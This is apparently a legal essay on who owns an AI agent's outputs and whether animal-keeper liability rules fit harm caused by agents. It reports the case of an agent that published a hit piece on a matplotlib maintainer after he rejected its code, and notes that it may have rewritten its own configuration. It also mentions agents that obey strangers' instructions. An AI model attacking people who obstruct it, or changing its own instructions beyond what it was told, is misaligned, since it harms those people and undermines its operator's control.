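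An owner can reply that the agent's work counts as hers. If Wetherbee had hired men to split the timber, nobody would have given the hoops to the men. This is a good reply, and it rules out Orphan as an owner, since Orphan is not a person and has no claim of its own. But the reply depends on the owner having paid for the labour, and an operator who rents an agent for a month has paid for it too.

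Fagan's argument from creation doesn't help Marta either. Parent built Orphan AI, whereas Marta subscribes to a service that two other companies built. If the yield belongs to whoever made the agent possible, it belongs to those companies. The comparison with mixed goods clearly favours the owner only when the owner is also the developer.

### Does full reward buy the right investment?

Fagan argues on welfare grounds that Parent will do less to develop Orphan AI if it expects to lose the results. He therefore wants accession to be all or nothing, because giving Parent all the profits would encourage it to increase the total, while splitting them between Parent and Orphan, Inc. would only divide them.

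The reasoning is sound, though incomplete. Suppose that spending *x* pounds on improving an agent produces results worth 200√*x* pounds. An owner who keeps everything will spend £10,000, the point at which another pound brings in only one more pound. The results are then worth £20,000, for a net gain of £10,000. An owner who keeps half will stop at £2,500. The results are then worth £10,000, and the net gain, counting both halves, is £7,500. Taking half the yield from the owner therefore reduces the total net gain by £2,500.

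But £10,000 is the right amount only if the owner receives what the results are worth to society. Suppose a rival would have designed the same bracket a month later. Marta's agent has then given the world a better lamp only a month sooner, while a patent would let her charge for it for years. Owners who expect such rewards will spend too much on being first, so a patent on the bracket would create the kind of race that accession prevents in the case of the calf.

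The calculation also assumes that only one party's spending matters. Marta's yield depends on how well she instructs the agent and how well the developers built it. If she keeps the whole yield and pays a flat subscription, the developers gain little from making her agent more inventive, apart from keeping her as a customer. If they took half, she would put in less effort. No split of the yield can give both sides the full return on their own spending. Parent avoids this problem because it builds, owns and runs Orphan AI itself.

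People would make some outputs with little or no reward. The UK government argues that copyright exists to encourage works that people would otherwise not produce, and doubts that AI-generated works need this encouragement when each additional one costs almost nothing to make. It adds that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain without an equivalent of section 9(3). That comparison is weak evidence because the three countries differ in many other ways.

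Companies are evidently using AI to write software without waiting for courts to confirm that they own the code. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) collects companies' own figures, including Google's statement that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024. Companies may be relying on secrecy to protect the code, or assuming that copyright covers it. Guadamuz suspects that existing law protects more of it than people think.

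Fagan is right that a share for Orphan would be wasted, because machines do not respond to economic incentives, as the D.C. Circuit observed of the Creativity Machine. But Orphan is a weak rival to Parent. A developer whose work went into the product has a stronger competing claim, and so does the public, which would gain from being free to copy it.

### What Marta gets

Marta's agent orders the lamps from a workshop. If the order binds her, she owns them because she bought them, so she doesn't need accession. The sales revenue is hers because customers buy from her shop and pay into her account. If another firm ran the agent and collected the money in its own account, the bank would owe that money to the firm, and Marta would have to rely on her agreement with the firm to claim it.

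Owning a lamp does not include owning the idea behind it. Any customer can unscrew the bracket, measure it and have it copied, so Marta's advantage mostly lasts only until somebody else notices the bracket. British law has a separate design right that may stop rivals from reproducing its exact shape for some years, but not from using the principle on which it works. In the United States, the USPTO guidance requires a human inventor for design patents too.

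Marta has a better claim to information she can keep secret. Trade secret law broadly protects information that is valuable because it is secret, whoever or whatever thought of it, provided that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Orphan, Inc. protects its algorithm this way, and Marta could do the same with her agent's method of predicting which lamps will sell in January. But a rival can lawfully work out the same method independently, and an agent that obeys strangers, as some did in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, might reveal it to them.

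Her listings fall in between. In Britain, section 9(3) probably gives her copyright in the agent's text and pictures. In the United States, she has copyright only in what she contributed herself, for example by rewriting a description or arranging the pictures in a creative way. The US Copyright Office has registered hundreds of works that include AI-generated material, but applicants must disclose that material and explain what the human author did. A competitor might therefore be free to copy a listing in the United States but would risk infringing her copyright by copying it in Britain.

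The agent that Marta's agent starts, to place advertisements, is the output that most resembles a calf. Accession sensibly makes it hers, although she never asked for it. Fagan would apply the rule even to an algorithm spawned a hundred years after the first, so long as the company that created the first still existed. (For agents that nobody can trace to a creator, he prefers first possession.)

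But Marta gets less than a farmer does. The advertising agent may be little more than a page of instructions, running on a developer's model under her account. The developer owns the model, and in the United States perhaps nobody owns a copyright in instructions that a machine wrote. Marta can change the agent or shut it down. But a rival that obtains the instructions can run an identical agent while hers keeps working, which a thief couldn't do with a farmer's cattle.

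### What the contract settles

Accession does not clearly settle ownership between Marta and the companies that built her agent, so their contract has to. A developer could demand a share of whatever the agent invents, but OpenAI told the UK government that it does not claim copyright over outputs. Suppose the terms of Marta's agent service go further and make her the owner of all output, transferring to her any rights the company has in it. Those terms settle ownership between her and the company before anyone knows there will be a bracket, so no court has to compare the value of her instructions with the value of the company's software.

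She needs to check the terms of every company in the chain, because the company that wrote the shopkeeping software can't transfer rights that the model's developer has kept. Even if she owns the output, the terms may restrict how she uses it, for instance by forbidding her to train a competing model on it.

The transfer covers only the rights the company has. If no human invented the bracket, the company has no right to a patent and cannot give her one. A clause calling her the owner stops the company from claiming the bracket, but it doesn't bind another shop that never agreed to it.

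Marta can get some of the protection of ownership through further promises. The workshop can agree not to sell the bracket to anyone else, and her Saturday student can agree not to discuss the January forecasts. Each promise binds only whoever made it. If another lamp shop subscribes to the same service and gives its agent the same problem, it may receive the same bracket and the same assurance of ownership.

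## When must the keeper of an animal pay for what it does?

Animal law has several rules, some stricter than others, and which one applies depends on the animal, the kind of harm and what the keeper knew. In England, if a farmer's cow breaks into a neighbour's garden and eats the cabbages, the farmer pays for them, however good the fence was. If the cow wanders onto a road and a car hits it, the injured driver usually has to prove that somebody was careless. The keeper of an escaped tiger pays for almost any harm it does.

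American law varies in the same way. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, asks whether any principle unites the strict-liability rules. He quotes the American Law Institute, whose Restatements are influential summaries of American law, as admitting that there is no single rule, "but rather a range of specific strict-liability doctrines".

### The common law's three rules

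Under the old common law, anyone who kept a wild animal was strictly liable for the harm it did. Judges presumed that the keeper knew it was dangerous and didn't let him prove otherwise. *Liability for animals* (Mulheron, 2016) describes a 1957 case in which a small dog snapped at Bullu, a Burmese circus elephant. Bullu went after the dog and knocked down a booth, which seriously injured a woman. The circus had to pay, even though Bullu had not attacked her and her manager had brought the dog in against the circus's rules.

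Tame animals came under the scienter rule ("scienter" is Latin for "knowingly"). The keeper of a dog or a horse was strictly liable only if the harm came from a dangerous tendency that he knew this particular animal had. He could learn of it from hearsay as well as from watching the animal. In one case, a nine-year-old girl's knowledge was enough to make her father liable.

Much therefore depended on whether an animal counted as wild or tame. In *McQuaker v Goddard* (1940), a camel at the zoo in Regent's Park crushed a visitor's hand in its teeth while he was feeding it apples. Experts called by the zoo said that camels are domestic animals everywhere. The court agreed, and because the zoo did not know that this camel was dangerous, the visitor lost. Ireland's Law Reform Commission doubted that the courts had one consistent test. Mulheron reports the commission's example of a circus zebra,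 which might be foreign and count as wild without being untamed or dangerous.

The third rule, called cattle trespass, made the owner of straying livestock strictly liable for damage on other people's land. It covered horses, sheep, pigs and poultry, but not dogs or cats. Claimants did not have to prove that the owner knew of any dangerous tendency, which makes sense because any cow will eat crops.

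The law was much more lenient towards owners when their animals strayed onto roads. In *Searle v Wallbank* (1947), a cyclist had hit a horse that escaped through a defective fence. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he could not recover damages even if the landowner had been careless, because landowners had no duty to keep tame animals off the highway. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, later pointed out the oddity that a farmer had to pay if his cattle ate some of a neighbour's crops, but not if they caused a bus crash that killed twenty people.

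The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* keeps versions of all three rules. Section 21 imposes strict liability for physical harm that livestock or other animals, except dogs and cats, cause by intruding on someone else's land. A paper from the South Carolina Bar (2019) also notes the exception for dogs and cats. Section 22 imposes strict liability for wild animals, and Section 23 for any animal whose owner or possessor knows, or has reason to know, that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its kind.

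According to Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), an introduction to that state's jury instructions, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable only if the injury came from a dangerous tendency that is typical of such animals or that the keeper had reason to know about. Someone who trips over a sleeping bear would probably have to prove that the keeper was negligent.

Sorting animals by species also ignores differences within a species. American courts generally assume that livestock are not excessively dangerous, although a ram may be much more dangerous than a ewe. A comment to section 23 suggests that courts might one day treat the males and females of a species separately. The Washington Court of Appeals quoted that comment in *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), a dispute over whether a ram's owner is strictly liable even without knowing that the ram is abnormally dangerous.

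### The English test since 1971

The Animals Act 1971 replaced the common law's strict-liability rules in England and Wales. It divides species into dangerous and non-dangerous. A species is dangerous if (1) people in the British Islands do not commonly domesticate it and (2) its adults are normally either likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or likely to make any damage they cause severe. Tigers meet both conditions, but horses fail the first. The Regent's Park camel might well lose its tame status today, because the Act considers only domestication in the British Islands.

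Under section 2(1), the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species must pay for any damage it causes, whatever precautions he took and even if he did not know the animal was dangerous. A separate statute requires keepers of certain dangerous wild animals to have a licence and insurance.

For every other species, section 2(2) sets three conditions, and an injured person has to prove all of them.

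Condition (a) requires either that the animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or that any such damage was likely to be severe. "Likely" means only that the damage was reasonably to be expected. In Leeds, a Great Dane called Hector, who weighed twelve and a half stone, bounded out from behind a bush and knocked a runner down a slope, breaking his ankle. The Court of Appeal considered the injury a mere possibility because Hector had never jumped at anyone before.

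Whether serious injury was likely depends on how broadly a court describes the event, as with foreseeability in negligence. Someone who falls off a horse is usually unlikely to be badly hurt, since riders fall off every week and get back on, but serious injury is likely when a rearing horse throws its rider onto tarmac and lands on top of her. Lord Justice Lewison noticed this problem in 2012 and thought no court had yet confronted it.

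Under condition (b), the danger must come from characteristics that are not normally found in the species, or are not normally found "except at particular times or in particular circumstances". In one case, a horse called Sebastian was terrified of farm machinery, and in another, a dog attacked people carrying handbags. Each trait was abnormal for the animal's species. The words about particular times and circumstances have caused far more trouble.

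Condition (c) is a new form of the old scienter requirement. The keeper must actually have known of the characteristic, not merely have had reason to know, though the knowledge of an employee in charge of the animal counts as the keeper's own. The courts have held that it is enough for the keeper to know that animals of that species can have the characteristic. In one case, a docile horse that had never reared before did so on a road and fell on its rider. The yard's owner was liable because she knew that such horses can rear.

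The keeper of a cow near Bridlington avoided liability under the same condition. Upset at losing her calf, the cow climbed a high gate, cleared a twelve-foot cattle grid and reached a road, where a car hit her and a passenger died. The keeper did not know that this cow, or any cow, could jump like that.

Under section 4, the owner of livestock that stray onto someone else's land is strictly liable, whatever the owner knew. This liability covers damage to land and property, and the cost of looking after the animals until the owner collects them, but not injuries to people. If a heifer strays into a garden, tramples the roses and breaks the gardener's foot, the gardener can recover for the roses under section 4, but must prove negligence or satisfy section 2(2) to recover for her foot. Liability is also strict, under a separate rule, when a dog kills or injures livestock. The Act abolished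 the immunity from *Searle v Wallbank*, so ordinary negligence applies on the roads too.

### Defences, and who counts as a keeper

A keeper does not pay for damage that was wholly the injured person's fault, and a court can reduce the award if it was partly their fault. A keeper is also not liable under section 2 to someone who voluntarily accepted the risk. In *Bodey v Hall* (High Court, 2011), an experienced horsewoman was riding as a groom in a pony trap when the pony bolted, tipping her onto her head. Her claim failed because the judge found that she had fully understood this could happen and had gone along anyway. The law does not treat employees as voluntarily accepting the risks of their jobs, so a stable hand can still sue.

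Trespassers can claim under section 2 only if the keeper was using the animal as a guard and doing so was unreasonable. In *Cummings v Granger* (1977), an untrained Alsatian that roamed an East London scrapyard bit a barmaid who had entered at night, knowing about the dog. She lost because she had accepted the risk and because it was reasonable to keep a guard dog in a scrapyard.

A keeper is anyone who owns an animal or has it in his possession, and the head of a household is also the keeper of an animal belonging to a child under sixteen in that household. An animal can have several keepers. When the owner of a horse named Sebastian became pregnant, she found another woman to ride him, and that woman died after he bolted away from a tractor. The Court of Appeal treated both women as keepers but still allowed the rider's estate to sue the owner.

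A keeper who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. Suppose a man releases his lynx on a moor because he can no longer afford to feed it. If it mauls a walker a year later, he is still liable. Without this rule, he could have avoided liability by abandoning the lynx just when it became most dangerous to others. The rule also applies to a keeper whose lynx escaped despite every precaution. Someone who takes in a stray to return it, or to stop it doing damage, does not become its keeper just by doing so, so the law doesn't discourage people from helping.

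At common law, a person who captures a wild animal generally stops owning it once it regains its natural freedom. The man on the moor could therefore still be liable for what the lynx does after he no longer owns it.

### The horses on the A380

One night in August 1996, something terrified three horses belonging to Andrew and Susan Henley in Devon, though nobody ever found out what. The horses pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one, then fled up a track and along a minor road for about a mile. One of them ran onto a dual carriageway and crashed into Hossein Mirvahedy's car, seriously injuring him.

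The trial judge found that the Henleys had not been negligent. Everyone accepted that a collision with a horse was likely to be severe, and that the Henleys knew horses bolt when frightened. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords therefore had to decide only whether condition (b) covered an animal behaving normally for its species in the circumstances.

In the unreported case *Breeden v Lampard* (1985), the Court of Appeal had favoured a narrow answer. It was not enough that animals of that species commonly behaved this way in such circumstances if the keeper had no reason to think this particular animal would. On such a reading, the words about particular times only stop the owner of a dog that bites everybody from arguing that biting is normal because any bitch will bite to protect her puppies. *Cummings v Granger* had supported the wider reading, under which a bitch protecting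 her puppies is also covered, because dogs do not normally bite except in circumstances like hers.

Three of the five judges chose the wider reading, so the Henleys had to pay. Lord Hobhouse explained that the law treats tame animals as not normally dangerous. A tame animal can still be dangerous because it differs from the rest of its species, or because special circumstances make an ordinary animal dangerous. The Henleys' horses fell into the second group, since horses do not usually gallop in blind panic through whatever is in front of them.

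The trial judge had raised the obvious objection that all times and circumstances are particular ones. If abnormal behaviour and behaviour that is normal in the circumstances both satisfy condition (b), the condition seems to exclude nothing. Lord Nicholls admitted that most cases would meet it, but thought it still excluded some accidents. For example, if a cow stumbles and falls on someone, the injury is likely to be severe because cows are heavy, but the condition isn't met because cows are heavy at all times, not just at particular ones.

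Lord Slynn and Lord Scott dissented. Lord Scott thought that the keeper of an ordinary animal should be strictly liable only for abnormal characteristics the keeper knew about, and that harm from normal behaviour, including a normal panic, should be left to the law of negligence. He also noted that under the Act's knowledge requirement, a professional who knows how horses behave is likely to be liable, while a novice who doesn't may not be.

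The majority's reading fits the words better, since the Act plainly mentions two kinds of characteristic. But the dissent is closer to the Law Commission's recommendation, which was to make keepers strictly liable for an attack by an animal they knew to be savage. Several later judges have said that Parliament cannot have meant liability to reach as far as the majority's reading takes it. Lord Nicholls took no side on the policy, which he left to Parliament. He wrote that the loss could reasonably fall on the person who chose to keep an animal known to be dangerous in some circumstances, but that it could also be argued that everyone should accept the ordinary risks of ordinary animals as "part of the normal give and take of life".

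### A calm horse and a frightened one

The High Court's decision in *Schoultz v Ball* (2022) made the consequences of *Mirvahedy* clearer. Early one December morning, a taxi on the A3 hit a mare that had left its field, and a passenger suffered a severe brain injury. The mare's owner, Vicki Ball, paid a livery business to look after it but accepted that she was still a keeper.

Everything turned on Lowri's mood. The passenger's lawyers argued that any level of fear would be enough, but the judge required severe fright or panic. After four days of hearings, including evidence from experts on collisions and on horse behaviour, she found that Lowri had probably been standing calmly across the inside lane. The accident happened because a large animal was in the road, and horses are always large. Ball owed nothing under the Act. (The passenger's claims against the livery owner and the taxi driver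 had been settled or otherwise resolved before the trial.)

This difference is hard to explain to the person in the car. In both cases the horses got out of a field and reached a fast road at night, and by then neither owner could do anything about it. A frightened horse is generally more dangerous than a calm one, but a horse standing still in an unlit lane is also dangerous. The distinction also makes it expensive to find out who must pay. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) reports another failed claim, by a rider whose horse had swerved on the gallops. After much thought, the judge could find only that the horse "saw or heard something, or thought it saw or heard something".

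It is unclear whether making keepers pay without fault makes them more careful. The former owner of one livery yard told Horse & Hound that its insurance "doubled overnight" after *Mirvahedy*, but this is one person's recollection, and it concerns premiums rather than accidents. A higher premium gives keepers a reason to have fewer horses, but it gives them a reason to build better fences only if insurers charge less for good fences.

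Dog bites would make a better test, because some American states have made owners strictly liable for a first bite while others have kept the scienter rule. Researchers could measure how hospital admissions for bites changed after a state changed its law, and compare that with the trend in states that kept theirs. Insurance claims would be a misleading measure, because a law that makes claims easier to win will produce more of them even if dogs bite no more often.

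### Working animals, pets and custody

Suppose a carriage company has a well-trained horse and a careful driver. A plastic bag blows across the street, and the horse bolts and knocks down a pedestrian. In England, the company probably has to pay, because it knows that horses bolt when frightened.

Section 833 of the German Civil Code, which LawEuro gives in English, makes keepers pay for the damage their animals do even if they were careful, with an exception for domestic animals that serve their keeper's occupation, business or subsistence. The keeper of such an animal does not have to pay if he took reasonable care in supervising it, or if the damage would have happened even with such care. He has to prove this, whereas in an ordinary negligence claim the injured person has to prove carelessness. The Lifescape Project, a rewilding charity, explains that lawyers call these "useful" animals,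 and gives farm animals, working horses, shepherd dogs and guide dogs as examples. All other kept animals are "luxury" animals. Someone who kept a horse for weekend rides, for example, would have to pay for the damage it did, however careful she had been.

The German exception assumes that whether owners had a choice about keeping an animal matters more than whether they profit from it. Nobody has to keep a horse for fun, but a farmer needs his animals to make a living, and a blind person may need a guide dog to cross the road. That need is a good reason to be lenient with the guide dog's owner, but a weaker reason to be lenient with the carriage company, which can buy insurance and add the cost to its fares. Under the exception, the pedestrian bears part of the cost of the carriage rides despite earning nothing from them.

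Switzerland treats all keepers alike. Under article 56 of its Code of Obligations (1911), both the carriage company and the weekend rider could avoid paying by proving that they took all due care, or that due care would not have prevented the damage. If somebody else provoked the animal, a keeper who has paid can try to recover the money from that person. The Swiss rule is close to negligence, except that the burden of proof is on the keeper, who knows how the animal was trained and supervised.

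French law is stricter and places liability on whoever controls the animal. Article 1243 of the French Civil Code makes the owner, or whoever is using the animal at the time, liable for the damage it causes, even if it has strayed or escaped. Liability depends on custody, meaning the power to use, direct and control the animal. The courts presume that the owner had custody unless he had passed that power to someone else. If the carriage company had sent its horse to an independent trainer, who was exercising it when it bolted, the trainer would probably be liable instead of the company. In England, the injured pedestrian could treat both as keepers. A French custodian can't avoid liability by proving that he took care, but he can rely on the victim's own fault or on an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.

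The French approach makes whoever could have steered the horse pay, which is sensible if that person has the money. The English approach gives the pedestrian a better chance of finding someone who can pay, but an owner may then have to pay for harm the horse caused while she was fifty miles away.

### Why make keepers pay?

The Law Commission's main reason for strict liability was that some keepers create a special risk. In its view, someone who knowingly keeps a savage Alsatian creates such a risk just as much as someone who keeps a tiger. This explains why the rule for wild animals is so severe. In a village where everybody keeps cows, each family exposes the others to much the same danger and they tolerate it from each other, but a family that keeps a tiger exposes its neighbours to a danger they don't impose in return. The argument is less persuasive for the Henleys, whose horses were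 ordinary.

Keepers also tend to know more about their animals than strangers do. A dog's owner, for example, has seen how it behaves around children. An owner who keeps the dog after a warning has chosen to accept a known danger, which is the best argument for the scienter rule. But Lord Scott's complaint about the ignorant novice applies here too. The American rule partly addresses it by including what a keeper had reason to know, though a court then has to decide what he should have inferred from the facts.

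A third argument is that the keeper can restrain the animal. He chooses the fence, the lead and the handler, while the driver on the A380 could do nothing about the Henleys' field. By itself, this supports only a duty to take care. If the keeper has already taken all due care, making him pay cannot improve the fence, although it may persuade him to keep fewer animals or none. Control also doesn't always make someone a keeper. A person who shuts a stray dog in her garage to protect the neighbours has complete control of it, but she is not its keeper under English law.

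The last argument is that whoever enjoys an animal's milk, labour or company should bear its costs. This seems fair to most people, and it explains why a passer-by should not have to subsidise somebody else's riding school, but it describes existing law poorly. German law is more lenient to people who earn a living from their animals than to people who keep them for pleasure. What a keeper owes also does not depend on how much he gained. Roman law did limit the amount by letting an owner hand over the animal instead of paying, which lawyers call noxal surrender. The man who released his lynx has no such option in England, and he is liable for what it does even though he no longer benefits from it.

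## Is an AI agent enough like an animal for keeper liability to fit?

A dog behaves in ways its owner did not choose, nobody can sue it, and its owner decided to have it. The same is true of an AI agent. Marta did not choose to leave a pallet on the pavement, the cyclist cannot sue the software, and Marta could have run her shop without it. If those facts justify making a dog's owner pay for a bite, they seem to justify making Marta pay for the cyclist's broken wrist.

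The comparison is also a good answer to the claim that a machine's autonomy excuses its owner. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019) points out, even the best trainer cannot control a horse at every moment, but the horse's owner can still be liable.

### From robots to agents

The best-known version of the argument, *Robots as Animals* (Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu, 2009), proposes that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domesticated animal is. An owner who supervised the machine well would owe nothing. *Liability in Robotics* (Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues, 2010) separates dangerous robots from safe ones, an idea borrowed from laws on dangerous dogs, and suggests that dangerous robots might need bans or restrictions.

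Kate Darling's book *The New Breed* also compares robots to animals. *Robotics Through Science Fiction* (2022) says the comparison is attractive because it lets lawyers skip the argument over how autonomous a machine is. A court can decide who pays for a fence damaged by a horse without determining how much free will the horse has.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, suggests adapting England's Animals Act 1971 to AI agents, with the user as the agent's keeper. An agent might belong to a "dangerous species" if it had known criminal features, lacked safeguards, or ran on an open model that nobody had red-teamed (deliberately attacked to find its faults). A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would be liable for the harm, regardless of intent. Krook is writing about criminal law, where the usual obstacle to holding the user liable is that the user never intended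 a crime.

Krook also cautions that an agent may never have misbehaved before, and that its user could hardly know it was dangerous if misbehaviour is random and sporadic. But this doubt about the proposal applies only to the Act's rule for ordinary animals, which Krook has merged with the rule for dangerous species.

Even for ordinary animals, sporadic misbehaviour is a weaker objection to liability than it looks. The yard owner whose docile horse reared was liable because she knew that horses can rear. By the same reasoning, an operator who knows that agents of a certain kind sometimes attack people who obstruct them could be liable the first time one does. Sporadic misbehaviour defeats the claim only when the operator had no idea that any agent could behave that way, just as the keeper of the cow that cleared a cattle grid had no idea that any cow could do so.

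### An agent attacks a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh turned it down. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that the task was open only to humans. Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had reserved it for beginners, and had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to make the change.

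On February 11 the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of "gatekeeping". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post's complaint that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The agent also linked to the post in the discussion of its rejected code. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online supported the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its website.

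The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints two of Shambaugh's later posts, in which he pieced together what had happened. The agent was publicly active day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The hit piece appeared eight hours into that period. An apology followed before the period ended, but the hit piece stayed online.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, newly released software for running agents, inside an isolated virtual machine that protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several companies, so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

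By this account, the operator hardly supervised the agent. The operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes, answer comments and blog frequently about its work. The operator's replies ran to five or ten words, and when the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to deal with the comment and not ask. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. Shambaugh got no explanation for the six days. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and activity on the agent's account then stopped.

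The operator also published the agent's configuration file, SOUL.md, a page of plain English that defines an OpenClaw agent's character. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", with instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. It also included instructions not to be obnoxious or leak private information, followed by "everything else is fair game". Nothing in the file mentioned attacking anyone. It contained an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator claims not to know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added.

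In the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an agent. He bases the first figure partly on the fact that the activity continued around the clock and the research was too fast for a person. The other two reflect the fact that the operator is anonymous and nobody can check their story. 404 Media gives another reason for caution, reporting that humans posing as AI were very active on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

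### What each rule would decide

If the operator ordered the attack, the operator is liable without any analogy to animals, just as a man who sets his dog on a neighbour is liable without any special rules for animals. Those rules matter in the 75% case, where the operator did not order the attack.

They have an immediate difficulty, which is that they were made for injured bodies and damaged property. Shambaugh's complaint is about his reputation. A legislature could extend them, though not easily in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not make publishers liable for defamatory falsehoods without fault. Suppose that some country has extended them anyway, and that the post contained false statements of fact that harmed him. (No court has decided whether it did. Shambaugh says that it included invented facts, but much of it was opinion,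 which defamation law usually protects.)

Under the wild-animal rule, the operator pays no matter how careful they were or what they knew, provided that agents like this one count as wild. The rule has a practical advantage here, since nobody would have to find out who wrote the line about not standing down. But it is hard to class a coding agent with a tiger when most coding agents do nothing worse than submit bad code. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, rejects the comparison for autonomous machines in general. He argues that they are not exceptionally dangerous and that some will be safer than the people they replace, as he expects of self-driving cars.

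The outcome under the scienter rule is less certain. The agent had apparently never attacked anyone before, so under the old common law the operator would probably owe nothing for the first attack. Under the reading of the English Act in *Mirvahedy v Henley*, Shambaugh could argue that the agent was dangerous in particular circumstances, when someone rejected its work, and that the operator knew this. That argument is much stronger if the operator wrote the combative lines than if the agent added them unnoticed, but Shambaugh would have to prove which happened, and he can't tell.

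After February 11 the operator certainly knew. If the agent had attacked a second maintainer in the next six days, the operator would have had to pay under the scienter rule. The agent attacked nobody else.

A negligence claim looks more promising for Shambaugh. The operator gave an opinionated agent a public blog, told it to respond as it liked and reviewed nothing. Reviewing any post that named a real person before it was published would have taken a few minutes. The operator could reply that nobody would have predicted an essay denouncing a volunteer over a chart library. Krook thinks this argument will often succeed for now, because agents take so many steps that their users did not foresee, but will weaken as the risks become widely known. The argument was probably strongest in February, when OpenClaw had been out for only weeks.

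The operator has no such excuse for leaving the attack online after hearing about it. Defamation law alone may be enough for that period. In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), English judges held that the owners of a golf club had published an insulting verse by leaving it on the club's wall, but that the verse was not defamatory.

Under the German rule, an operator's liability would depend on why they kept the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator ran it as a social experiment rather than for a living, so it would be a "luxury" animal and the operator would have to pay however careful they had been. If a software company had used the same agent to fix bugs in code that its products relied on, the agent would be a working animal, and the company could avoid paying by proving that it had supervised the agent properly. Marta's shop agent would also be a working animal.

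It seems odd that Shambaugh's claim should be harder to win because the agent was earning somebody money. But the rule puts the burden of proof on the keeper, which suits agents better than horses. Shambaugh could see only what the agent did in public, whereas the operator had the messages and could have kept a complete log. A horse's keeper has no comparable record to show a court. An operator who had sent five-word replies would probably lose once the court saw the messages.

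### Where an agent is unlike a dog

The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the analogy between robots and animals. In passages quoted by Philosophical Disquisitions, they argue that people create every part of a robot and fully understand its circuits, whereas animals come from nature and their owners can only train them. They would still hold manufacturers and owners liable, but on the grounds that robots are manufactured products that are somewhat unpredictable.

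The blog replies that centuries of breeding have made domestic animals partly artificial too, and that nobody fully understands a machine that large teams assembled from other people's parts. Both replies are fair, but Johnson and Verdicchio are right that an agent, unlike a dog, has a maker who could have built it differently. The analogy draws attention from the developer to the keeper, when the developer may be the better party to hold liable.

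The blog's most useful point is about control. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. We could make dog owners carry a device like that, but we don't, mainly because it would be cruel. Unless agents turn out to have interests of their own, that reason doesn't apply to them. The law can therefore require much more control from an agent's keeper than from a dog's, including a working off switch and a limit on what the agent may publish or spend.

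Agents also follow written instructions, which makes them easier to restrain than dogs and leaves evidence of what their keepers wanted. But strangers can give them instructions too, as Shapira and colleagues found. A stranger can provoke a dog, but could also persuade an agent by email to transfer its owner's savings. Bullu's circus had to pay even though the animal was provoked, and the Swiss rule lets a keeper pursue whoever provoked the animal. An operator might struggle to find the sender of an anonymous email.

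Copying causes more trouble for the scienter rule, which assumes that the dog that bit someone last year is the same dog today. In the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh describes the agent that attacked him as "ephemeral, editable" and says it "can be endlessly duplicated". Its operator kept changing the model, and the agent may have changed its own file. If it had attacked someone else a month later while running on another company's model, the operator could have argued that it was a new animal with no history of attacks.

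On the other hand, one copy's behaviour is much better evidence about the other copies than one Alsatian's bite is about other Alsatians. Suppose 10,000 shops run agents with the same model and the same instructions. If each owner is liable only after learning that her own agent is dangerous, the public could suffer 10,000 first incidents without compensation. Treating a known incident in one shop as knowledge for every owner would leave only one uncompensated. That rule makes more sense for identical copies, provided that the owners have some way of hearing about the incident.

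Whether keeper liability fits depends most on the kind of harm. When a horse breaks someone's leg, the person has clearly suffered a harm that the law protects against. But Marta's agent may cost a rival shop £20,000 by undercutting its lamp prices, which is ordinary competition. A keeper liable for every loss her agent caused would have to compensate her competitors. So before keeper liability could cover financial and reputational losses, someone would need to decide which of them count as wrongs.

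### What is a species of agent?

The Animals Act sorts animals by species because members of a species behave alike. A similar law for AI agents could sort them by the model they run on, the instructions in their configuration, or the tools they can use.

The model is the most obvious basis for a legal category, but the same model can power a shopkeeper, a tutor and a tool for summarising meeting minutes, and MJ Rathbun ran on several models. An agent's configuration explains its behaviour better, but it is a poor basis for a legal category because anyone can change it in a minute and a dangerous configuration file may look harmless. A commentator whom Shambaugh quotes in the AI Incident Database called MJ Rathbun's file "very tame".

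Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, considers it arbitrary to classify AI systems the way the law classifies animals. Programmers have trained every AI system to do some human task, so in a sense all of them are domesticated, and nobody can look inside one for a vicious tendency. This is a good objection to sorting agents by temperament, but they can still be sorted by their tools, because anyone can check whether an agent is able to send money, publish under its own name or move a robot arm. Under the English Act, a species can also qualify as dangerous because any damage it does is likely to be severe. The severity of the damage an agent does depends heavily on its tools, since it can't defame anyone in public without a way to publish.

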